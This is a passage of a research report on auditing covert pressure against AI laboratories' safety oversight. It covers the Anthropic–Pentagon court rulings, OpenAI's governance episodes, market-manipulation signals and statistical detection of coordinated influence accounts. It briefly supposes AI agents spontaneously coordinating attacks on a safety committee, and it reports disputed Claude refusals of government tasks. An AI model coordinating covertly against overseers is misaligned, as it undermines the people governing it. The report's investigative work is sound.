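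Finally, the measures went much further than the stated risk required. Trump's order covered agencies with no national security role, and Hegseth's ban applied to business that had nothing to do with the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. If the department had wanted only to stop relying on Claude, it could have stopped buying it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

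The fifth question of the pretext test has a close equivalent in retaliation law. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not just that it could have. Lin found that the government had not proved this. In her reading, officials had quietly negotiated for a deal while making a public example of the company. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic due process and made the designation unlawfully, but she rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

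### A second court disagreed

After a federal judge ruled against the designation, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for this because the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another statute, which Anthropic had to challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington.

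That court, the D.C. Circuit, had refused to suspend the parallel designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* sets out the majority's reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Since Anthropic could enforce its contract through how it trained the model, the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail when needed. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

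Much of the difference comes from the two statutes. The statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, explains that the statute before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate one. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority held that this broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, an openly declared restriction was enough, even if the department did not fear sabotage.

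The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could technically enforce its two restrictions on military use. Lin treated the restrictions as purely contractual and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. PJ Media mentions refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. An auditor with access could give the military version of Claude the disputed requests and record which ones it refused. Refusals would support the department's worry about reliability, but they wouldn't justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

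Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's August judgment. Its earlier appeal against her March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported its argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings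 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the case teaches about covert pressure

The pressure was open. Trump and Hegseth acted under their own names, and the department had said for months that it wanted unrestricted use of Claude. Lin's finding of pretext means that the government gave a false reason for punishing Anthropic, but it was clear who was applying the pressure and what they wanted the company to do. An ordinary policy motive also explains much of the pressure, since a military that dislikes a supplier's terms will press for better ones and may then go elsewhere. That motive is a much less obvious reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude for its own payroll.

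An auditor looking for covert pressure will seldom have evidence this good. Lin had the government's internal memo, both sides of the correspondence and sworn explanations that she could compare with one another. A company investigating a customer has mainly its own files, but these can still answer some of the same questions:

| Question | Evidence in the Pentagon case | What a company's own files may show |
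|---|---|---|
| Did the actor behave as though the reason were true? | Earlier clearances, the "very close" email, talks about Mythos | Whether the customer kept renewing or expanding its orders |
| When did the reason appear, and did it change? | The memo, then two differing declarations | Each version in letters, drafts and notes of calls |
| Did the demand go too far? | A ban on unrelated business | Whether the demand affects products the customer doesn't use |
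| Did others face the same demand? | A clause for every military AI contract | Very little, unless other suppliers agree to talk |

The government's public orders are enough to explain why Anthropic's customers reacted in similar ways. If a hundred companies write to a laboratory with similar worries within a few weeks, an auditor may wrongly suspect that somebody has organised them, so the auditor should first look for an event that all the senders could have known about. A rival could still exploit such an event by privately encouraging a few customers to threaten to leave. Those threats would be difficult to distinguish from the real ones without asking the customers whether anyone had encouraged them.

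### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023 was also mostly open, but it came from several sources at once. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The non-profit board had full legal power to do this, and neither the staff nor investors in the business it controlled had a vote.

OpenAI's investors had other kinds of leverage. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its computing power. Within three days of Altman's firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that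 there were jobs for everyone. The offer made the threat more credible, because the staff could leave together without losing their salaries or their access to computing power. The board could still have kept its decision, but it risked losing most of the company's staff.

The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Many of those who signed the letter may still have wanted Altman back for other reasons, and the letter alone can't show how much the sale mattered to any of them. An auditor would want to compare signing rates between employees who had shares to sell and recent recruits who had none, but over 90 per cent of the staff signed, so there would be few refusals to compare.

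Altman returned within days. Only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the affair for OpenAI, attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Later testimony makes it less likely that outsiders engineered the removal itself. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo about him for the independent directors. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever described the complaints against Altman as coming from inside the company. He also recalled discussions, after the removal, about merging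 OpenAI with Anthropic. Those talks began too late to have caused the decision, though an auditor would still want to examine a rival's involvement at that moment.

Sutskever took part in the events and had his own conduct to defend, so his account needs support from documents. But it fits well with the public sequence, in which an internal dispute led to the removal and open pressure from a partner, investors and staff then reversed it.

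### The 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The group included xAI, Musk's competing AI company. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that Musk was already suing to stop.

Musk presented the offer as a way to return OpenAI to its original purpose as an open, safety-focused organisation. His lawyers also argued that if the charity gave up its assets, it should receive what an independent buyer would pay. They told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board stopped the conversion. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February, and its chair, Bret Taylor, called it an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition. In April OpenAI countersued and called the offer a sham meant to interfere with its restructuring and fundraising.

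The pretext test is inconclusive here because Musk's offer to withdraw is consistent with his stated concern for the charity, but would also have suited a competitor who wanted to block OpenAI's restructuring. Musk could have had both motives. Even a failed bid could harm OpenAI, because it gave regulators a high price against which to judge whatever the non-profit received. An auditor would ask whether the bidders had firm funding commitments, what research they did into the assets, and whether they had a plan for running the organisation if the board accepted.

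The group's public list of members also did not include everyone Musk had approached. In sworn answers during the lawsuit, he said he had discussed financing the bid with Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also competes with OpenAI. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. The bid was still open pressure, but the episode is a reason to ask any openly named bidder who else has offered money and on what terms.

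In August 2025 the judge allowed OpenAI's claim about the bid to proceed. The trial of Musk's own claims ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had brought them too late and the judge adopted its finding. The finding defeated his case against OpenAI but did not settle whether the bid had been sincere.

### Financing with governance conditions

Some investors had more direct leverage over the restructuring than Musk did. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

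The sequence suggests that the money mattered, but OpenAI had announced its plan to restructure in December 2024, before the SoftBank agreement, so SoftBank did not give it the idea. Any company that wants to raise very large sums also has an ordinary reason to offer investors conventional shares. The condition is better evidence that investors made it expensive to abandon or postpone the restructuring than that they prompted it.

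An auditor also needs the exact wording of the investors' condition. In May 2025, with the SoftBank condition already in place, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring went ahead with the non-profit still able to appoint the company's directors. An auditor who recorded only "financing conditional on restructuring" would miss that two different structures could satisfy the condition, one with stronger oversight than the other. The auditor should also ask the directors whether anyone told them that a particular safeguard would put the financing at risk.

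### What market filings can reveal

When an AI developer lists its shares, outsiders can influence it in a new way, but the disclosure rules also give auditors some new records to check. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares generally has to disclose the stake. An investor who wants to influence control of the company normally files a Schedule 13D within five business days, stating the purpose of the investment, the source of the money and any agreements about the shares. Passive investors can use a shorter form. Directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10 per cent usually have two business days to report a trade.

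These filings can expose a false claim of independence. If an investor publicly attacks a company's safety committee while reporting a passive stake, an auditor should ask whether the investor qualified to report as passive. Agreements listed in a 13D may connect shareholders who seemed to be acting separately. But an investor can avoid filing by staying below 5 per cent, and even 1 per cent of a company worth $2 trillion is $20 billion. The rule also doesn't cover shares without votes, such as the Class N shares held by Anthropic's strategic partners. Large investment managers report many of their holdings each quarter, but they have 45 days to do so, and the report may come too late to explain a vote.

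Bets against a company are harder to trace. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, while a put option gains value when the share price falls. The total number of shares sold short is published about twice a month, without the names of most sellers. A sudden rise in that total before an anonymous attack on the company is worth noticing, although an investor may also have sold short to protect another investment.

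Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, studied attacks of this kind in *Short and Distort* (2020), using 1,720 pseudonymous articles published between 2010 and 2017 that criticised medium-sized and large listed companies. He tracked the share price after each article appeared and options trading around the same time. He also compared writing styles to find authors who might have used more than one name.

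On average, prices fell after the articles and then recovered sharply. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or roughly $12 million an article. The options trading suggested to him that some authors, or people working with them, had bet on the fall. His analysis of writing style indicated that authors who lost the market's trust sometimes returned under new names. This is good evidence of a pattern across many companies, but it doesn't show that every pseudonymous critic was a manipulator. A price can also recover because investors overreacted to an honest article.

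An auditor could adapt the method to an AI developer. Suppose a pseudonymous author claims in an article that the developer hid a failed safety test, and the developer's shares fall by 6 per cent on a day when the market falls by 1 per cent. If the shares normally move one and a half times as much as the market, the market's fall would account for 1.5 percentage points of the drop, leaving 4.5 unexplained. A recovery over the following week, together with unusual purchases of put options just before the article appeared, would fit the pattern that Mitts found. A lasting fall would fit it less well, and might mean that investors had good reason to believe the claim.

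Anthropic listed so recently that there is hardly any trading history from which to estimate normal movements in its shares. It is also far larger than most of the companies in Mitts's sample, so one article might barely move its price. The method doesn't work for a developer with no publicly traded shares. Where it does work, it will probably show that someone attacked the company to make money. That would be market manipulation, but the author may not have cared whether the safety committee changed its rules. To connect such an attack to oversight, the auditor would still need evidence that a director or committee member acted on it. Usually only a regulator with access to brokers' records can find out who bought the options, so a company that sees this pattern should report it rather than try to identify the trader.

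## Detecting media campaigns and coordinated accounts

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to Chinese influence operators, and on a linked group of X accounts that attacked OpenAI. The report shows how investigators connect accounts made to look unrelated. There was no sign that the operators targeted the company's internal oversight, but an auditor who suspected a campaign against a safety committee would look for similar evidence.

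### How OpenAI connected the accounts

OpenAI called one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake then posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. The users also had ChatGPT edit reports on their work, including one that discussed building believable everyday personas on Facebook. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

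The users behind the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", wanted comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technological dominance. They told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other requests, about protests, petitions and police incidents, resembled the work of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

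The accounts that attacked OpenAI appeared on X in late 2025. They posted variations on a claim that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result, which OpenAI says was entirely false. None of them seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's own models. The company therefore couldn't trace the posts through ChatGPT and had to rely on how the accounts behaved in public:

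- They repeatedly interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts on X and amplified them.
- Some of them reposted a message that a "Tech and Tariffs" user had written with ChatGPT.
- Accounts from both groups quoted the same post, by an unrelated verified user, within a few hours of each other.
- All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025, with few or no followers and only a few posts.
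- X appears to have suspended all of those accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment.

The creation dates are weak evidence by themselves, because many people open accounts in any season. Quoting the same post within hours is also weak evidence if the post was popular. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it and judged them all inauthentic, which makes a coincidence less likely, since a popular post would normally attract some ordinary users too. But OpenAI may have judged the accounts partly by the same thin profiles and recent creation dates, so the check adds less than it seems to. The reposted message is better evidence because OpenAI could trace its text to a particular ChatGPT user.

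This evidence makes a good case that the accounts belonged to one network, but a much weaker one about who ran it. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reported that OpenAI could not directly attribute the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. One of the campaign's accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese-origin operation had used, but OpenAI said this was not enough to connect the two. It also noted that the attacks coincided with a new tariff on Chinese goods and a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority. That is a plausible motive, but tension between the two countries is so frequent that a campaign in almost any month would coincide with some dispute or policy change.

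### How far the posts travelled

The Breakout Scale ranks operations by how far their content spreads. OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating on the scale and put the fake Latin American think-tank in Category Five. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed six categories so that investigators could compare operations that were still running.

| Category | Where the content spreads | Example |
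|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and faded within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network, as of 2020 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
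| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people | A claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which Trump repeated in 2016 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior officials resigned |

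"Tech and Tariffs" was in Category One because its posts stayed on X and drew little or no visible response. OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon" separately. OpenAI's examples were from X, but it also wrote that the operators posted on multiple platforms. That would put the campaign in Category Two even if nobody outside it shared the posts.

The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo cites two opposing rallies that Russian operators secretly organised in Houston in 2016. The operation reached Category Six because the operators had encouraged people to bring guns, yet fewer than a dozen protesters turned up on one side and about 60 on the other. He is just as wary of audience figures. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the same operators' Facebook posts, but that figure doesn't measure how many people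 noticed them or how often.

A more serious weakness for an auditor is that the scale can lead outsiders to underrate an operation aimed at a few people. An operation against a laboratory's governance may need to persuade only three or four people, and it could do so without any of its posts becoming popular. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism, noting that some operations try to build relationships or join a community instead of seeking a large audience. If a few fake customers persuaded a committee to shorten its tests, the operation would strictly belong in Category Six because it led to concrete action. But an outside investigator would see only a handful of ignored posts and would probably put it in Category One.

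### Earlier campaigns against companies, and foreign coverage of data centres

OpenAI compares the attacks on it with the 2022 campaign against Lynas, a rare-earths company. The network behind that campaign later targeted Appia Rare Earths & Uranium, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth, after announcements of new production in North America. According to *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think-tank FDD, the 2022 accounts posed as Texans to encourage opposition to rare-earth plants.

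In both cases, false accounts exploited local concerns to attack private companies in an industry that the Chinese government considered strategic. This similarity doesn't show that the operators were connected. The rare-earth findings are easier to trust because outside investigators, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant, produced them, while OpenAI investigated an attack on itself.

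The timing of the rare-earth attacks suggests that an auditor could check when new accounts appear. If new accounts start attacking a laboratory's safety committee in the week after it delays a model, the auditor can compare their number with how many appeared after earlier delays and after similar announcements by other laboratories. If a similar surge follows every major announcement in the industry, it is probably an ordinary reaction to news.

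Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers foreign attention to American data centres between January and June 2026. Alethea, a company that monitors online campaigns, counted roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, or about four a day. It describes three layers of activity:

- State outlets such as Russia's RT and China's CGTN criticised data centres openly.
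- Covert operations spread fabrications. One Russian operation, Storm-1516, put a false earthquake story about an Armenian data centre on an imitation of the TechCrunch website.
- Anonymous accounts mass-produced AI-generated content, including Facebook groups run from Bangladesh under names such as "Life in Oklahoma".

Only some of this counts as an influence operation. RT and CGTN publish under their own names, so their articles are open pressure even when they are misleading. The Bangladeshi groups misrepresent who runs them, but Alethea gives no evidence that a state paid for them, and they may just have wanted clicks. Alethea's clearest example of covert fabrication concerns a data centre in Armenia, which is weak support for a claim about American public opinion. Alethea also mentions a comic strip that Chinese operators made with ChatGPT. The strip seems to come from the same activity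 that OpenAI reported, so an auditor shouldn't count it twice.

The figure of 700 is hard to interpret without knowing how many articles those outlets published, or how often they had mentioned data centres the year before. It is also unclear whether every mention was hostile. Alethea sells the monitoring platform it used for the research, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious. It explains little about its method, beyond saying that "coordinated" reflects its own assessment. The New York Times covered the findings the day Alethea published them, but that coverage isn't independent confirmation. Alethea does state that the local opposition is real and that foreign states did not create it.

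### Building a network of similar accounts

OpenAI's investigators had known accounts to start from. An auditor may have only several thousand posts attacking a laboratory's safety committee and no idea which accounts to examine. Researchers deal with this by looking for pairs of accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. The work has six steps:

1. Collect the posts on the subject from a fixed period, along with posts by ordinary users on similar subjects at the same time.
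2. Choose the traces to compare, such as shared links, reposts, timing and similar text.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is on each trace, and link the similar pairs in a network.
4. Work out how much similarity chance would produce, and keep the links that exceed it.
5. Look for clusters, which are groups of accounts with many links among themselves.
6. Review each cluster by hand.

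Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) provide a good worked example of steps 2 to 4 in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, using reposts, hashtags and web links. Two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that share a famous one, so they give each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 5 of them shared gets a weight of 5.3, and a link that 500 shared gets 1.1.

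Each account then has a list of numbers, one for each item, equal to the number of times the account used the item multiplied by the item's weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Researchers can also compare accounts on different platforms this way, as *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) did with shared links before the 2024 American election.

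Very active accounts share many items by chance, so a high similarity alone is not evidence of coordination. Silva and colleagues therefore simulate accounts that are just as active but choose items at random, with popular items appearing as often as in the real data. For each combination of activity levels, they draw 100,000 simulated similarities and count the number, b, that are at least as high as the real one. The pair's p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + 100,000). A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1 in 100 simulated pairs were at least as similar as the real pair.

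The correction can reverse a conclusion. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose members were therefore less alike than most pairs would be by chance. Under the chance model, two accounts that had each used hashtags 500 times typically had a similarity above 0.9.

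### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 accounts discuss a laboratory during one month and could repost any of 50,000 posts. Two of them repost 100 posts each. If both chose at random, they would have 100 × 100 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 reposts in common on average. The auditor finds that they have 12 in common, which looks like near-certain coordination.

But people favour popular posts. If 33 of each account's reposts come from the same 100 popular posts, two unconnected accounts would share an average of 33 × 33 ÷ 100 = 10.9 of those posts by chance. The remaining 67 reposts add 67 × 67 ÷ 49,900 = 0.09, for a total of about 11. The two accounts would share 12 or more about 40 per cent of the time, so the overlap is very weak evidence of coordination.

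An overlap of 20 would happen by chance in only about one pair in 12,000. But if all 1,000 accounts had the same reposting habits as these two, about 40 of their 499,500 pairs would reach 20 by chance. The auditor would have to raise the threshold to 22 to reduce that to about one.

Combining several traces often helps. If a pair of accounts has p-values of 0.2 for reposts, 0.1 for hashtags and 0.05 for links, none is striking, but their product is 0.001. Silva and colleagues found that multiplying the p-values modestly improved their results. They warn that the product isn't a true probability because the traces depend on one another. For example, people who repost the same campaigner are likely to use her hashtags as well.

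### Choosing a chance model and checking the clusters

The result in the example depended on what the auditor assumed ordinary users would do. Analyzing the timing of posts requires the same kind of assumption. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four chance models that make different assumptions about ordinary users. One keeps each account's usual hours, so that two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious. Another keeps the pattern of interest in each item, to allow for people reacting to the same breaking news. In data from 26 operations, the choice of model changed how detectable most kinds of coordination appeared to be.

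No single null model suits every case. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) tested several on three networks unrelated to social media. One model produced no false links but found only 43 to 69 per cent of the links that a more exact method had confirmed. On two of the networks, two other models found all the confirmed links but also many unconfirmed ones. The more cautious model is usually the better choice for an audit that could end in an accusation, although a failure to find links is then weaker evidence that the accounts were not coordinated.

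Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how strong coordination must be before any test can detect it reliably. They give each pair of accounts a score that averages 0 if the two are independent and rises as the pair's p-value falls. For a small group of k accounts among n, the average score inside the group must exceed roughly √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)). Forty accounts among 10,000 would need an average score of about 0.53, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.22, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. Below that threshold score, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 34 per cent, whatever test the auditor uses.

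The formula is an approximation for large populations, and it assumes that the pairs' scores are independent, which they seldom are in practice. It is still a useful guide to when a negative result should be reassuring. Three independent and equally strong traces would lower the required score from 0.53 to about 0.31, so it helps to collect more than one.

Clusters need particular care because software that looks for them nearly always finds some, even in random data. Iannucci and colleagues found that their methods returned groups with significantly dense links even when those groups were not the operation they were looking for. They also cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues that re-examined claims of cooperation between different states' operations. Once that study added ordinary accounts for comparison, it found no statistical evidence of cooperation.

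Most of the real evidence comes from manual review. In *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024), researchers isolated a dense cluster of accounts on X, then examined their profiles, content and links. The accounts had similar descriptions and artwork and promoted the same outside websites, which led the researchers to related activity on YouTube. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) recommends a similar mix of automated and manual work, and placing more confidence in a finding when several signals coincide.

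A reviewer who knows that software has flagged a group tends to find something wrong with it. One remedy is to mix the flagged clusters with groups of ordinary accounts and not tell the reviewer which are which. For each cluster, the reviewer should look for an innocent connection, such as a union, a university course or a newsletter that asked its readers to post. An openly organised petition may produce a denser cluster than an influence operation does.

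### How well the methods work

Most tests use accounts that Twitter removed for taking part in state operations and ordinary accounts that discussed similar subjects. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random operation account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested five traces on 49 million tweets connected with operations from six countries or groups of countries. With the settings that earlier studies had used, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61. Even after the researchers tuned the settings with the correct answers in hand, it ranged from 0.52 for similar text to 0.72 for shared links. Operators in different countries used different tactics, as the share of operation accounts that appeared in each similarity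 network shows:

| Trace | Cuba | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same tweets | 94% | 59% | 58% |
| Reposting the same users quickly | 71% | 34% | 12% |
| Sharing the same links | 44% | 94% | 77% |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 82% | 60% | 17% |
| Posting similar text | 73% | 90% | 32% |
| All five combined | 97% | 97% | 84% |

Combining the traces, and looking for accounts linked to many others rather than accounts with one very strong link, raised the average AUC to 0.83. A model trained on labelled examples did better still. With all the countries pooled, it found about 70 per cent of the operations' accounts, and about 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to operations.

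These results may somewhat overstate the method's performance. The data included at most 100 tweets from each ordinary account. In the Chinese data, ordinary accounts averaged about 46 tweets and operation accounts about 2,700. Since active accounts look more alike by chance, some of the success may come from detecting active accounts. Luceri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how it identified the operations, so the labels could contain mistakes.

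Silva and colleagues, who did correct for activity, reported an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations for the best version of their method, but results varied widely. The method separated the two groups almost perfectly for a Venezuelan operation and scored 0.97 for the Cuban one. For one of the Iranian operations it scored 0.34, which is worse than guessing, and an auditor without labels could not have known that the ranking was reversed.

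The method also left out accounts with too little activity to compare. Its filters required at least ten relevant posts, and only about half of the operation accounts in the nine datasets passed. The accounts that accused OpenAI of losing their data had only a few posts each, so a similar analysis might not have scored them. An auditor should report how many accounts the software could not assess and should not treat them as cleared.

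When few accounts are fake, even a good detection method will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts discussing a laboratory are fake, and that a method finds 70 of them but also flags one in 500 real accounts, or about 200. The resulting list is useful for manual review, but publishing it would falsely accuse real critics, who make up about three-quarters of it.

### AI-written posts and accounts run by agents

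Matching text used to be one of the more promising traces of coordination. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020), argued that similar wording in supposedly original tweets could reveal more than reposts do. They focused on similar tweets that different accounts posted within seconds of each other. Luceri and colleagues compared tweets up to a year apart and did little better than guessing. Dropping the time limit may explain some of the difference, because people who discuss the same subject for a year will often write similar sentences.

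Language models weaken this trace further because they can express one idea in many ways. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that most detection methods rely on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. It also cites an experiment in which bot detectors lost accuracy against a simulated network controlled by a language model. Comparing the meaning of posts instead of their words might help, even across languages, but nobody has yet established how much coordination this would detect. It could also flag honest critics who happen to agree with one another.

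Checking individual posts for AI writing is not a good way to detect coordinated accounts. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), people identify AI text correctly only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and software is unreliable on short posts. Many genuine critics also use a chatbot to improve their English, so even a perfect detector would not show whether someone was lying about who they were.

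In simulations from the same research, adding 80 AI agents who opposed the prevailing view raised the share of opposition by 12.5 per cent in a debate on abortion and 33.2 per cent in one on capitalism. Each message looked ordinary, and their coordination showed only in the overall shift. The other participants were also simulated, so the figures are not a forecast of how directors or the public would react.

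Agents may still leave patterns that network methods can detect. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents can reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns even when no human directs them. That would make the accounts easier to group, but it would also make the operator's intentions harder to establish. If a supplier set up twenty agents to promote its products and they began attacking a safety committee together, the auditor would need to see the instructions the supplier gave the agents to find out whether anyone had intended the attacks.

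An auditor should therefore give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites in some 20 languages. The agency often rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. But it had registered the websites within ten weeks, kept them on shared infrastructure and paired each one with an X account. Once, the sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. An outsider could have found several of those signs without knowing that Claude had written anything.

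### What a developer can see in its own logs

AI developers have evidence that platforms and outside researchers lack, because some operators use the developers' models to plan and write their campaigns. Anthropic could trace the 70 websites to a single Claude account. In another case, it found one person in Bangladesh who had used 29 accounts to produce false news and had written that "no one knows the news is fake". A social network might have suspected deception from the published videos, but it would not have seen that admission.

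Logs can also show who the operators say they work for. Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic checked several of their roles against public sources. OpenAI's logs similarly contained the instructions to leave Xi out of cartoons and the internal reports about running fake accounts. Such statements are useful but not always reliable. For example, an operator who targeted Malaysian voters had a dashboard showing millions of views, which Anthropic said it could not verify.

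A developer sees only the work that people do with its own models. OpenAI's logs were of limited help with the accounts that attacked the company, because those accounts seemed not to have posted ChatGPT's text. Logs also may not reveal who paid for a campaign. Anthropic suspected that someone with an interest in the Congo–Rwanda conflict had paid the French agency, but it could not confirm who. Developers sometimes learn of an operation from outsiders. Anthropic began investigating a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group.

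Outsiders can't check most of this. They can examine websites, dates and posts on X, but they have to trust the developer's account of the prompts. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, so an auditor can't use its report to estimate how common such operations are.

The problem is more serious when the developer is also the target. OpenAI wants to protect its reputation and needs data centres, and its report portrayed criticism of the company and its data centres as partly the work of a foreign government. OpenAI was also the main source for the conclusion that the claims about compromised user data were false. The Breakout rating was not independent either, because Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team.

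OpenAI's report is more credible because it includes findings that went against the company's interest. It put the attacks on OpenAI in the lowest category and acknowledged that the data-centre debate was genuine. Members of Congress still called for inquiries into whether China was fuelling the opposition. An auditor who receives a similar report from a laboratory should ask for the full list of accounts the investigators considered, including those they ruled out. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the investigators found a network among a hundred hostile accounts or just picked out the ten that matched. An outside researcher could review the relevant logs in confidence and say whether they support the conclusion.

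The logs contain private conversations, some of which may belong to the laboratory's genuine critics. A search should start from accounts that investigators already have reason to link to deception, never from a list of people who have criticised the safety committee. Someone outside the communications and policy teams should approve the search.

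## Following the money behind critics, allies and expert bodies

A sponsor can have real people make its case instead of using fake accounts. It can pay a critic to attack a laboratory's safety committee, or pay a friendly institute to praise a weak one, and hide its involvement in either case. Public records show some of these payments, often a year or more late, but they seldom show whether the money changed what anyone wrote.

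### How hidden support travels

Money can reach a critic or an ally by several routes:

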